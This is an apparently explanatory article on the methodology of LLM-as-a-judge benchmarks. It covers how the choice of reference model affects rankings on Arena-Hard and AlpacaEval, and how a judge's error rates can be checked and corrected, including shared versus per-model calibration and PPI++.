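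| Judge | Best reference | τ with best reference | τ with Llama 4 Maverick | τ with o3 | Average of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.827 | 0.818 | 0.901 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Four models tied | 0.948 | 0.922 | 0.662 | 0.884 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-4.5 | 0.957 | 0.905 | 0.766 | 0.873 |
| Qwen3 235B | GPT-4.5 | 0.965 | 0.827 | 0.801 | 0.902 |
| Qwen3 8B | o1 and o3 Mini | 0.965 | 0.835 | 0.818 | 0.904 |

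With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking had five of the 231 pairs in the wrong order when Gemma 3 27B was the reference and 21 when o3 was. With GPT-OSS 120B as the judge, the o3 ranking had 39 wrong. Each reference's τ, plotted against its position in the full pairwise ranking, formed an inverted U, with the best references in the middle of the ranking and the worst at the two ends.

The result is most consistent for strong reference models. o3, which was the strongest model when DeepSeek-V3 was the judge, was the worst reference with all five judges, whether the researchers compared the resulting rankings with the full pairwise ranking or with the human ranking.

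There are exceptions at the weak end. When DeepSeek-V3 or either Qwen model was the judge, Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models, was the second-worst reference or tied for second worst. With the two GPT-OSS judges, it was a better reference than average. With GPT-OSS 120B, the worst references after o3 were o4 Mini (0.766) and o3 Mini High (0.784). The order of the models changes from judge to judge, so Llama 4 Maverick may not have ranked near the bottom with the GPT-OSS judges.

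The best reference also depends on the judge, so the results are more useful for ruling out poor references than for choosing the best one. Gemma 3 27B was the best reference when DeepSeek-V3 was the judge, but its τ fell to 0.835 with GPT-OSS 20B, below the average for that judge. o1 was more dependable, with a τ of at least 0.939 for every judge. Arena-Hard's own reference for hard prompts, o3 Mini, was better than average with four of the judges and slightly worse than average with GPT-OSS 20B.

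Whether a model is middling depends on the models it is compared with, and all 22 in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that ranking a group of stronger models would require a stronger reference. o3 was a poor choice because most of the other models were well below it, but it could be a reasonable one for a group mostly at its level. o3 Mini did well in this experiment, but much stronger models were available when Yorke used it in October 2026, and compared with those it would be near the weak end of the curve.

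A smaller experiment on AlpacaEval shows the effect of weak reference models more clearly. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared 11 models, again using each as the reference, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

| Reference | τ with the full pairwise ranking | Pairs in the wrong order, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2 72B | 0.964 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.927 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Yi 34B, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.891 | 3 |
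| Llama 3.1 405B, Guanaco 65B, GPT-4o | 0.818 | 5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (preview) | 0.782 | 6 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.600 | 11 |

This time the worst reference was Falcon 40B, an older and much weaker model, rather than one of the strongest. That supports the explanation based on distance, since references did badly when they were much stronger or much weaker than most of the other models. But with only 55 pairs, each additional error lowers τ by 0.036, so most of the differences in the table come from a few pairs.

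### Agreement with people

The two studies seem to conflict on AlpacaEval, where Xu, Gaur and colleagues found little difference between tiers and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found large differences between references. They used different models and judges, but they also measured different things. A full pairwise ranking reflects the judge's preferences, so comparing against it shows how well a single reference reproduces the ranking that judge would give with many more comparisons. Comparing against a human ranking also shows where the judge disagrees with people, which changing the reference doesn't necessarily correct.

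On Arena-Hard, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the 11 references that best reproduced the full pairwise ranking agreed with the human ranking about as well as the other 11 did (average τ of 0.483 and 0.476). Qwen3 235B was among the four worst references for agreement with the full pairwise ranking (0.844) but the second best for agreement with the human ranking (0.571). Don-Yehiya and colleagues report an inverted U for agreement with the human ranking too, but apart from o3, the references that reproduced the judge's full ranking poorly were no further from the human ranking than the rest.

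An earlier study, *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), also used the human ranking but found a different pattern. It compared 18 models on the prompts of AlpacaEval and the first Arena-Hard, using each model in turn as the reference. For most strong judges, agreement with Chatbot Arena fell as the reference got stronger. This looks like a downward slope, without the rise at the weak end that would make an inverted U. The study used models that ranked highly on Chatbot Arena, so perhaps none was too weak to be a good reference. The paper gives the relationship only in plots and calls for further investigation, so it is weaker evidence than the other two studies' results for individual references.

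Gao and colleagues also tested how much less an evaluator agrees with people when it uses one reference instead of the full pairwise ranking. The reference was the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and the judge chose the better answer.

| Judge | Arena-Hard, all pairs | Arena-Hard, one reference | AlpacaEval, all pairs | AlpacaEval, one reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.843 | 0.817 | 0.778 | 0.791 |
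| GPT-4o | 0.804 | 0.826 | 0.748 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.817 | 0.765 | 0.765 | 0.712 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.673 | 0.582 | 0.503 | 0.425 |

With the two strongest judges, the single reference was sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse, losing at most about 0.04. The loss was about 0.05 on both benchmarks with Llama 3.1 70B, and up to 0.09 with GPT-4o mini. Eighteen models make 153 pairs, so a loss of 0.05 means about four more pairs in the wrong order.

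How strong a reference is also depends on the task. *Language Model Council* (2024), which ranks models on highly subjective tasks, first tried the June 2023 version of GPT-4 as the reference on 5% of its data. GPT-4 was not competitive on these tasks, so the other models' scores were inflated and the best models were hard to tell apart. The paper then switched to Qwen1.5 32B, which separated them better. GPT-4 had the second-highest τ of the ten references in the human-vote experiment, so a model that works well as a reference for general chat can still be a poor one for a specialised benchmark.

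### Is the reference as important as the judge?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that changing the reference affected agreement with the human ranking at least as much as changing the judge. They argue that the reference therefore deserves as much attention as the judge, though evaluators usually give it less. The table shows Kendall's τ with the human ranking for each of their judges.

| Judge | Full pairwise ranking | Average single reference | Best single reference | Worst single reference (o3) |
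|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.495 | 0.480 | 0.581 | 0.324 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.514 | 0.510 | 0.590 | 0.305 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.419 | 0.413 | 0.495 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.429 | 0.415 | 0.505 | 0.295 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.333 | 0.343 | 0.419 | 0.257 |

Switching from the worst judge to the best raises τ by 0.181 with the full pairwise ranking, while switching from the worst reference to the best raises it by 0.162 to 0.295, depending on the judge. (The paper's summary gives 0.181 to 0.305, which doesn't quite match its detailed results.) A bad reference can outweigh the benefit of a better judge. GPT-OSS 120B had the highest agreement of the five judges when it compared every pair, but with o3 as the reference, its τ was lower than that of Qwen3 8B, the weakest judge, with an average reference.

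Comparing the ranges somewhat understates the judge's effect relative to the reference's, however, because there were 22 references and only five judges, and a larger group tends to have a wider range. The standard deviation, which is less sensitive to group size, was between 0.042 and 0.066 across references and about 0.07 across judges, so by this measure the judge mattered slightly more. The ranges also depend heavily on single models. Without o3, the range across references falls to between 0.133 and 0.200. Without Qwen3 8B, which the researchers included as a cheaper alternative, the range across judges falls to 0.095.

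The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of reference when weak judges are included. Gao and colleagues tested 12 judges, some small and old, and compared all pairs of models on Arena-Hard's prompts. Kendall's τ with the human ranking ranged from 0.843 for GPT-4 Turbo to 0.177 for the first version of Mistral 7B, a much larger difference than any Don-Yehiya and colleagues found between references. But the three best judges, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, were within 0.04 of one another. For an evaluator choosing among good judges, the choice of reference may therefore matter more than the choice of judge.

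For most references, using only one reduced the ranking's agreement with human judgments only slightly. In the experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, the average single reference fell at most 0.015 short of the full pairwise ranking on this measure. With o3 as the reference, the shortfall was between 0.076 and 0.219. An evaluator who picked a reference at random would usually have avoided this larger shortfall, but the researchers note that evaluators typically pick the strongest model they know of.

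## How can evaluators check whether a reference suits the models they are testing?

Every model still gets a score when the reference is poor, so evaluators can't tell from the leaderboard alone that anything is wrong. The full pairwise ranking that showed o3 to be a poor reference costs more than ten times as much as an ordinary run. Of the cheaper checks, one needs human ratings for some of the models, and the rest need only the judge's verdicts.

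### Agreement on models with close scores

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, pointed out that researchers validate automatic measures on systems of very different quality, then use them to compare a new system with one that is almost as good. They proposed testing a measure in the range where people use it. For a chatbot benchmark, the procedure is:

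1. Collect models that have both a benchmark score and a trusted human rating, for example from Chatbot Arena.
2. List all pairs of these models, and keep only the pairs whose benchmark scores differ by less than a chosen margin. A sensible margin is the size of improvement that papers usually report.
3. Calculate Kendall's τ on those pairs, and repeat with wider margins.

Deutsch and colleagues tried this on ROUGE, which scores a summary by the words and phrases it shares with a human-written one. The papers they surveyed reported an average improvement of 0.5 ROUGE points. Across all pairs of systems, ROUGE's τ with human judgments was 0.45 on one dataset and 0.73 on another. For pairs less than 0.5 points apart, τ fell to 0.08 and 0.0, about what guessing would give.

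Xu, Gaur and colleagues applied the method to chatbot benchmarks, using Chatbot Arena as the human ranking. They put the typical reported improvement at 2 points for most benchmarks and 0.5 points for MT-Bench.

| Benchmark | All pairs | Under 10 points apart | Under 5 | Under 2 | Under 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.869 | 0.730 | 0.517 | 0.196 | 0.280 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | 0.815 | 0.763 | 0.616 | 0.319 | 0.116 |
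| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 0.470 | 0.325 | 0.207 | 0.000 |
| MixEval | 0.808 | 0.633 | 0.333 | 0.384 | 0.142 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 0.739 | 0.555 | 0.076 | −0.250 |
| MT-Bench | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.746 | 0.583 |

Ignoring ties, length-controlled AlpacaEval orders about 93% of all pairs correctly, but only about 60% of pairs less than 2 points apart. MT-Bench looks better in the table only because its scores span a much narrower range. At its own margin of 0.5 points, its τ is 0.349.

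The values for the closest pairs are very uncertain. On one of the datasets that Deutsch and colleagues used, 16 systems made 120 pairs, about 24 of them within 0.5 ROUGE points. If each of those 24 pairs were an independent coin toss, τ would have a standard error of 0.2. Xu, Gaur and colleagues report a τ of −1.000 for MixEval-Hard on pairs less than 0.3 points apart. Every pair was therefore in the wrong order, which would be very unlikely with more than a few pairs. Evaluators who run this check should report the number of pairs alongside τ.

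### Is the drop just a result of narrowing the range?

Any correlation falls when we look at a narrower range, even if the benchmark is equally accurate everywhere. We can estimate how much of the drop this explains. Suppose benchmark scores and human ratings follow bell curves, and the benchmark's errors are equally large for all models. An overall τ of 0.869 then corresponds to a correlation ρ of 0.98. If two models' scores differ by *d* standard deviations, the chance that people put them in the same order is

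Φ(ρ*d* / √(2(1 − ρ²))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AlpacaEval win rates of the 20 references that Xu, Gaur and colleagues tested have a standard deviation of about 12 points. If length-controlled scores are spread about as widely, we would expect a τ of roughly 0.2 for pairs under 2 points apart, 0.5 under 5 and 0.7 under 10. The observed values are 0.196, 0.517 and 0.730. Narrowing the range could therefore account for the whole drop, and the results don't show that AlpacaEval is worse at judging similar models than different ones.

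The human rankings are also noisy. When Deutsch and colleagues ranked systems twice, using human judgments of two random samples of summaries, the two rankings agreed with a τ of at most 0.8 to 0.85. People probably couldn't order some close pairs reliably either. To deal with this, Gao and colleagues kept only pairs in which people clearly preferred one model, meaning that the models' 95% confidence intervals on Chatbot Arena don't overlap. Agreement between the benchmarks and people still fell sharply when the models were similar, so noise in the human ranking doesn't fully explain the drop.

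Neither objection makes a small improvement more trustworthy. On these data, a two-point gain on AlpacaEval reflects a real difference about 60% of the time. The overall τ of 0.869 comes mostly from pairs that are easy to order, so it doesn't show that small gains are reliable. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, notes more generally that a benchmark can have a high overall reliability coefficient and still be unreliable for the models that matter most. Even so, Deutsch and colleagues expect quality to rise if a measure keeps rising over many papers, although some of the individual improvements aren't real.

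An evaluator also can't tell from a low τ on close pairs whether the reference, the judge or the prompts caused it. τ also falls on close pairs in MixEval and MT-Bench, which have no reference model. To isolate the effect of the reference, an evaluator would have to repeat the check with several references and keep everything else the same. Xu, Gaur and colleagues did this on AlpacaEval with references from four tiers of capability. For pairs under 2 points apart, the average τ ranged from −0.006 with references from the second-strongest tier to 0.136 with those from the weakest.

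The weakest references may have done best here because of how the check selects pairs. When most models easily beat the reference, two models whose win rates are within 2 points of each other can differ much more in strength, which makes them easier to order. Win rates of 49% and 51% correspond to a difference in strength of 0.08 log-odds units, while 94% and 96% correspond to 0.43. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by selecting pairs with close human ratings instead of close benchmark scores, which is better for comparing references.

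### How often does the reference separate two models?

Human ratings are rarely available for a model still in development. Don-Yehiya and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't need them, which they call informativeness. It is the share of prompts on which two models get different verdicts against the reference, averaged over all pairs of models. For *N* prompts and *M* models,

informativeness = (number of pairs with different verdicts, summed over prompts) / (*N* × *M*(*M* − 1)/2).

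For example, suppose an evaluator compares models A, B and C with a reference on four prompts.

| Prompt | A | B | C | Pairs with different verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear win | Slight win | Slight win | 2 of 3 |
| 2 | Slight win | Slight win | Slight loss | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | Slight win | Slight loss | Slight loss | 2 of 3 |
| 4 | Clear loss | Clear loss | Clear loss | 0 of 3 |

Six of the 12 pairs differ, so the informativeness is 50%. If the evaluator counts only wins and losses, prompt 1 no longer separates any of the models, and the informativeness falls to 33%.

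On Arena-Hard v2.0, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, informativeness was lowest when o3 was the reference, at 45%, and highest when o3 Mini was, at 61%. Even with o3 Mini, about 39% of the verdicts don't help to separate an average pair of models. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models, was the second-least informative reference, at 51%.

These percentages must have been calculated by treating clear and slight preferences differently. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so its informativeness could be no higher than about 17% if only wins and losses counted. But the win rates that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used to rank models ignore the strength of preference. Evaluators should calculate informativeness from the same kind of verdict used for the ranking, or it will look higher than it is.

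Informativeness is more useful for ruling out bad references than for choosing among good ones. Across all 22 references, it explained 59% of the variation in how well a reference reproduced the full pairwise ranking, but the five least informative references accounted for most of this. Among the 17 references with informativeness above 56%, it explained only about 6%. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B both had an informativeness of about 58%, yet Gemma was the best reference for this judge and Qwen was one of the worst.

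A high value also doesn't mean that the verdicts are right. If a judge picked one of the five possible verdicts at random each time, two models would get different verdicts on 80% of prompts, a higher rate than with any of the real references. *Reliability* notes more generally that an analysis of consistency can't detect systematic bias, such as a judge's preference for the answer it sees first.

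### How many prompts are enough?

Once evaluators know the informativeness of a reference, they can estimate how many prompts they need. Don-Yehiya and colleagues use a sign test, which counts how often model A gets a better verdict than model B and how often the reverse happens, and ignores prompts on which the verdicts are the same. Suppose A does better on a share *q* of the informative prompts. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the required number of informative prompts is approximately

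*n* = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(*q*(1 − *q*))) / (*q* − 0.5)]².

Dividing *n* by the informativeness gives the total number of prompts.

| Split on informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total with o3 Mini as reference | Total with o3 as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% to 45% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% to 40% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% to 35% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% to 30% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

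Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750 prompts, which is enough to reliably detect a 60% to 40% split with any of the 22 references, but not a 55% to 45% split, even with the best one. The chance of detecting the smaller split would be about 69% with o3 Mini as the reference and 58% with o3.

A test that accounts for the size of each difference needs fewer prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues simulated the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, in which the difference between a clear win and a clear loss counts more than the difference between a slight win and a tie. For an average reference, it needed 930 prompts, fewer than the sign test's 1,143 but still more than the benchmark has.

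The true requirements are probably higher, for two reasons. First, the calculation uses a one-sided test, which is appropriate only if the evaluator decided in advance which model should be better, as when testing an improved version of an existing model. On a leaderboard, either model could be ahead, so evaluators would need a two-sided test, with about 783 informative prompts, or between 1,284 and 1,740 in total. Second, the calculation uses the average informativeness over all pairs of models, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe as an approximation. Two similar models will usually get the same verdict more often than an average pair, so they need more prompts than the table shows.

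A power calculation deals only with noise, so it gives no warning of bias in the judge.

### A pilot with ten prompts

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a small pilot could estimate a reference's informativeness before a full evaluation. They drew 10 prompts and between 3 and 22 models at random, calculated the informativeness of each of the 22 references on this sample, and compared the results with those from the full benchmark. They repeated this 30 times for each number of models. The correlation was above 0.86 with at least three models and above 0.9 with at least eight. The strongest and weakest models were always among the three least informative references.

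To run such a pilot, an evaluator would:

1. Choose a few candidate references, using an existing leaderboard to leave out the strongest and weakest models.
2. Take a random sample of prompts and a few models that span the range of capability to be tested.
3. Have the judge compare each model with each candidate, and calculate the candidates' informativeness.
4. Drop any candidate that is clearly below the others.

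With five candidates, eight models and 10 prompts, this takes 400 comparisons. A full run of eight models against one reference takes 6,000.

Ten prompts may not be enough, however. With three models, they give only 30 pairs of verdicts per reference, so each estimate of informativeness has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Informativeness varies much less than that across the 22 references, with a standard deviation of under 4 points. Some of the noise affects all references equally, since they share the same prompts and models, but a correlation of around 0.9 still looks too high for a single pilot. It may have been calculated from the average of the 30 repetitions, which together use up to 300 prompts. A pilot with 100 prompts would reduce the standard error to about 3 points and would take 4,000 comparisons in the example above, which is still fewer than one full run.

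A pilot misses whatever informativeness misses, and its result applies only to models like those in the sample. If much stronger models join the leaderboard later, the evaluator has to run the pilot again.

### Changing the reference

The most direct way to find out whether a ranking depends on the reference is to repeat the comparisons with one or two others. The evaluator keeps the prompts, the judge and the models' answers the same, and reports how much the results change. The table gives an example from WildBench, using results listed by Xu, Gaur and colleagues. It shows the human ratings of the benchmark's top four models and their scores against each of its three references, where 0 means level with the reference.

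| Model | Against GPT-4 Turbo | Against Claude 3 Haiku | Against Llama 2 70B | Chatbot Arena rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.66 (1st) | 43.26 (1st) | 52.54 (1st) | 1285 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −4.39 (4th) | 40.92 (2nd) | 50.15 (3rd) | 1268 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −1.32 (2nd) | 39.06 (3rd) | 47.95 (4th) | 1260 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024 preview) | −4.25 (3rd) | 37.84 (4th) | 51.32 (2nd) | 1245 |

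GPT-4o comes first with every reference, but the other three models change places whenever the reference changes. An evaluator with only the GPT-4 Turbo results would have ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet fourth, while human voters ranked it second.

Changes in rank can exaggerate the problem, as they can in the 20 rankings by Xu, Ruis and colleagues. When models are compared against GPT-4 Turbo, only 0.14 points separate third place from fourth. It is more useful to report each model's range of scores, the τ between the rankings, and which pairs change order.

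An evaluator can use bootstrapping to separate the effect of the reference from sampling noise. Deutsch and colleagues used this method to estimate the uncertainty of their scores. For a benchmark of 750 prompts, the evaluator draws 750 at random with repeats allowed, recalculates the ranking against the same reference, and does this about 1,000 times. This requires no new judgments. If two models often change order between these samples, it is unsurprising if they also change order with a new reference. If each reference gives a stable order but the order differs between references, the evaluator has found a bias that more prompts won't remove.

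An evaluator can't tell which ranking is right just by changing the reference. On WildBench, GPT-4 Turbo was a better reference than Haiku for ordering Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 70B, but a worse one for Nemotron-4 340B and Yi-1.5 34B. Voters preferred Nemotron to Yi, and Nemotron scored higher than Yi against Haiku (28.86 to 24.76) but lower against GPT-4 Turbo (−21.04 to −17.29). If only one pair matters, the evaluator can have the judge compare the two models directly.

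Agreement between references can also be misleading. Two references that are both far stronger than the evaluated models may give similar rankings because they share the same weakness, so the alternatives should differ in capability and preferably come from different developers. Even then, all the rankings depend on the same judge. On Arena-Hard v2.0, most references reproduced the judge's full ranking far better than the human ranking. An evaluator who changed the reference would therefore usually have seen much the same ranking, with no sign that human voters disagreed.

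## Can a judge's error rates measured on one model be applied to another?

Human labels on some of the answers can reveal a fault that affects all of the judge's comparisons, which changing the reference can't do. Evaluators use the labels to estimate the judge's error rates, and a formula from epidemiology uses those rates to correct the judge's score. When evaluators reduce the labelling by reusing error rates measured on one model for later models, the labelled model acts as the reference, even if the judge never compares another model with it.

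### How the correction works

Suppose the judge marks each answer right or wrong, and people's labels count as the truth. The judge's sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of right answers it accepts. Its specificity, *q*₀, is the share of wrong answers it rejects. If a model answers a share θ of the questions correctly, the judge accepts a share

*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1).

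This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. The same formulas work for win rates if "people prefer this answer" replaces "this answer is right".

We can write the first equation as *p* = Jθ + (1 − *q*₀), so each extra point of true accuracy raises the raw score by only J points. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, J is 0.6. A model that is right 30% of the time gets a raw score of 48%, and one that is right 95% of the time gets 87%. The raw score is too high for models with true accuracy below 75% and too low for those above it, and the gap between these two models shrinks from 65 points to 39. Evaluators comparing models of very different capability therefore have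 good reason to correct the scores, even if the judge's error rates are the same for every model.

### When the error rates differ between models

Now suppose a judge is equally good at recognising two models' right answers but misses more of model B's mistakes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 65% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Specificity | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| J | 0.7 | 0.5 |
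| Raw score | 65.5% | 70.0% |
| Corrected with the model's own error rates | 65.0% | 60.0% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 65.0% | 71.4% |

Correcting each model's score with the judge's error rates on that model (model-specific calibration) recovers the true scores. Correcting both scores with the judge's error rates on A (shared calibration) puts B 6.4 points ahead when it is really 5 points behind. The raw scores already put B 4.5 points ahead, so shared calibration makes the error worse.

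When the formula uses the same error rates for both models, the specificity terms cancel, and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. J is positive for any judge better than chance, so shared calibration never changes which model scores higher. It therefore doesn't help an evaluator who only wants to know which model is better. The corrected difference may also be too large or too small if the judge's error rates differ between the models.

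Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derived the size of the error. If Δ*q*₁ and Δ*q*₀ are the evaluated model's sensitivity and specificity minus the reference model's, then with plenty of data

bias = [θΔ*q*₁ − (1 − θ)Δ*q*₀] / J,

where θ is the evaluated model's true accuracy and J is the judge's value on the reference model. For model B, this gives (0.4 × 0.2) / 0.7, or 11.4 points. With a worse judge whose J on the reference model was 0.2, the same difference in specificity would produce a bias of 40 points.

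The signs of the two terms also matter. If the judge accepts fewer right answers and more wrong ones from the new model, the terms partly cancel. If it is more lenient and accepts more of both, the terms add up.

### The argument for reuse

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) showed when a judge's error rates can be reused, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The judge's chance of accepting a right answer must be the same for the labelled answers as for the answers to be scored, and so must its chance of accepting a wrong one. The two sets can contain different shares of right answers. If neither chance changed from one model to another, an evaluator could measure error rates on a model that is right 30% of the time and use them for one that is right 90% of the time.

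The Rogan–Gladen estimator has an advantage over simpler corrections when the labelled and new answers differ in accuracy. Suppose 75% of the labelled answers and 50% of the new ones are right, and the judge again has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The judge accepts 75% of the labelled answers, so its average error on them is zero. A method that only subtracts this average error would leave the new answers' raw score at 60%, which is 10 points too high. The Rogan–Gladen estimator gives 50%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation that varied the accuracy of the labelled set from 25% to 75%.

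Lee and colleagues justify the condition by noting that evaluators usually use the same judge and prompt for both sets. But the judge may still find one model's mistakes easier to spot than another's, or its right answers easier to follow. They acknowledge that length, style or type of prompt could break the condition, and suggest measuring separate error rates for short and long answers.

Their experiments don't test the condition across models. The simulation assumes constant error rates. They applied the correction to six models on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, and it reduced the bias for all six. But they apparently estimated each model's error rates from a tenth of its own comparisons, so this result supports calibrating the judge separately for each model rather than reusing error rates from another model.

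Their results also help to explain why reuse is attractive. Lee and colleagues compared two ways of using a fixed number of human labels: measuring the judge's error rates, or averaging the labels to estimate the model's accuracy directly. Even in the best case, where the model is right half the time, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 0.85 for the first method to be more precise. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although GPT-4.1 mini was on the easier AlpacaEval. With this estimator, an evaluator who collects new labels for every model would often get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge. Much of the saving in labels therefore depends on reusing those from an earlier model.

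### Testing reuse on MMLU-Pro

Fiedler first tested reuse in simulations of two models whose true accuracies were 5 points apart. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, shared calibration was more biased than the raw scores, and its confidence intervals contained the true difference less often. Even when J differed by only 0.05, the intervals missed the true difference too often at moderate values of J.

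The simulations were fairly favorable to shared calibration because Fiedler set sensitivity equal to specificity. The two then change in the same direction, so their effects partly cancel for any model that is right more than half the time.

Fiedler then compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, using Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as judges. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key replaced human labels. Fiedler used a third of the questions to measure the judges' errors and the rest to compare the models. Qwen 2.5 represented an older model that already had labels, and Gemma 3 represented a new model scored using the judges' error rates on Qwen.

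The table shows Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points. The last column gives the results of PPI++, a method that uses labels for both models.

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 / Qwen 2.5 | True lead | Raw scores | Shared calibration | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 / 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 / 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
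| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 / 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | 0.64 / 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Law, Mistral Large | 0.14 / 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| Law, Gemma 4 | 0.39 / 0.49 | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | +1.0 |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | 0.34 / 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 | 0.37 / 0.43 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +5.5 |

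Shared calibration gave estimates further from the true difference than the raw scores did in all eight comparisons. In six of them, its 95% confidence interval excluded the true difference. In biology with Mistral Large as the judge, the interval ran from −49 to −19 points, so an evaluator would have been confident that Gemma 3 was much worse when it was actually better.

The larger difference between the models was in the judges' sensitivity, although Fiedler emphasises their low specificity in biology. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's. According to the bias formula, this difference and a small one in specificity would lower Gemma's estimated accuracy by about 46 points. The actual estimate was 24%, 52 points below Gemma's true accuracy of 77%.

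Both judges accepted the same share of Gemma's right answers in biology, 74.6%, which suggests that the cause was in the answers rather than in one judge. The task may also have contributed, because the answer key counts an answer as right if the model chose the right letter, while the judges were looking for sufficient reasoning. If a model often gives the right letter after thin reasoning, the judges' measured sensitivity would be low even if they did exactly what Fiedler asked. Evaluators could have the same problem whenever models differ in how much of their reasoning they show.

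A low J also led to a large error for the reference model itself. Using error rates measured on its own answers, Qwen's corrected score in biology was 58%. Its true accuracy was 72%, just outside the interval of 38% to 70%. Mistral Large's acceptance rate on the test answers was about 5 points lower than its measured error rates implied, and dividing by a J of 0.38 turned this gap into a 14-point error.

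### Does the difference in J give enough warning?

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the J values with a confidence interval. The evaluator shouldn't share error rates between models if the interval excludes zero, and sharing may still be unsafe even if it includes zero.

In biology, this check gave a clear warning, as the differences were −0.29 and −0.35 and both intervals were well away from zero. In mathematics, it gave no clear warning because both intervals included zero, yet shared calibration produced a confident lead for Qwen when the two models were practically equal.

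Looking at sensitivity separately would have revealed a difference between the models for one of the two judges. Mistral Large's sensitivity on mathematics was 0.06 lower for Gemma 3 than for the other model, with an interval of −0.10 to −0.02. This difference was not clear from the estimate of J, which also includes specificity. Specificity is much less certain because it is measured on wrong answers, and both models answered about three quarters of the mathematics questions correctly.

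Comparing J between models also misses the most damaging kind of change. Suppose the judge is more lenient towards the new model, so that sensitivity rises by 0.1 and specificity falls by 0.1. J doesn't change, but the bias is 0.1/J, or 20 points if J is 0.5. A similar shift occurred in engineering with Mistral Large as the judge, where sensitivity was 0.055 higher for Gemma 3 and specificity was 0.159 lower. The interval for the difference in J included zero, but the formula gives a bias of 12 to 36 points, whatever Gemma's accuracy. Shared calibration overstated Gemma's lead by about 20 points.

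Putting the two differences into the bias formula is therefore better than adding them together. But estimating the bias precisely takes many labels. Suppose the new model is right 70% of the time, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Even if the evaluator knows the reference model's error rates exactly, estimating the bias with a standard error of 2 points takes about 875 labels of the new model's answers. Measuring the new model's accuracy directly to the same precision takes about 525. Fiedler notes that once a judge has proved stable across a set of models, an evaluator can spread the labeling work for such checks over later evaluations. That helps with new prompts for the same models, but the judge's error rates could still be different on a new model.

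### Calibrating on each model's own answers

The method in the last column of the table, PPI++, is a form of prediction-powered inference. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimated accuracy = *Y* + λ(*p*₁ − *p*₂),

where *Y* is the share of labelled answers that people marked right, *p*₁ is the judge's raw score on the unlabelled answers, and *p*₂ is its raw score on the labelled ones. For example, suppose people marked 70% of a labelled sample right. The judge accepts 74% of that sample but only 71% of the remaining answers, so the sample was probably a little easier than the rest. With a λ of 0.5, the estimate is 70 + 0.5 × (71 − 74) = 68.5%.

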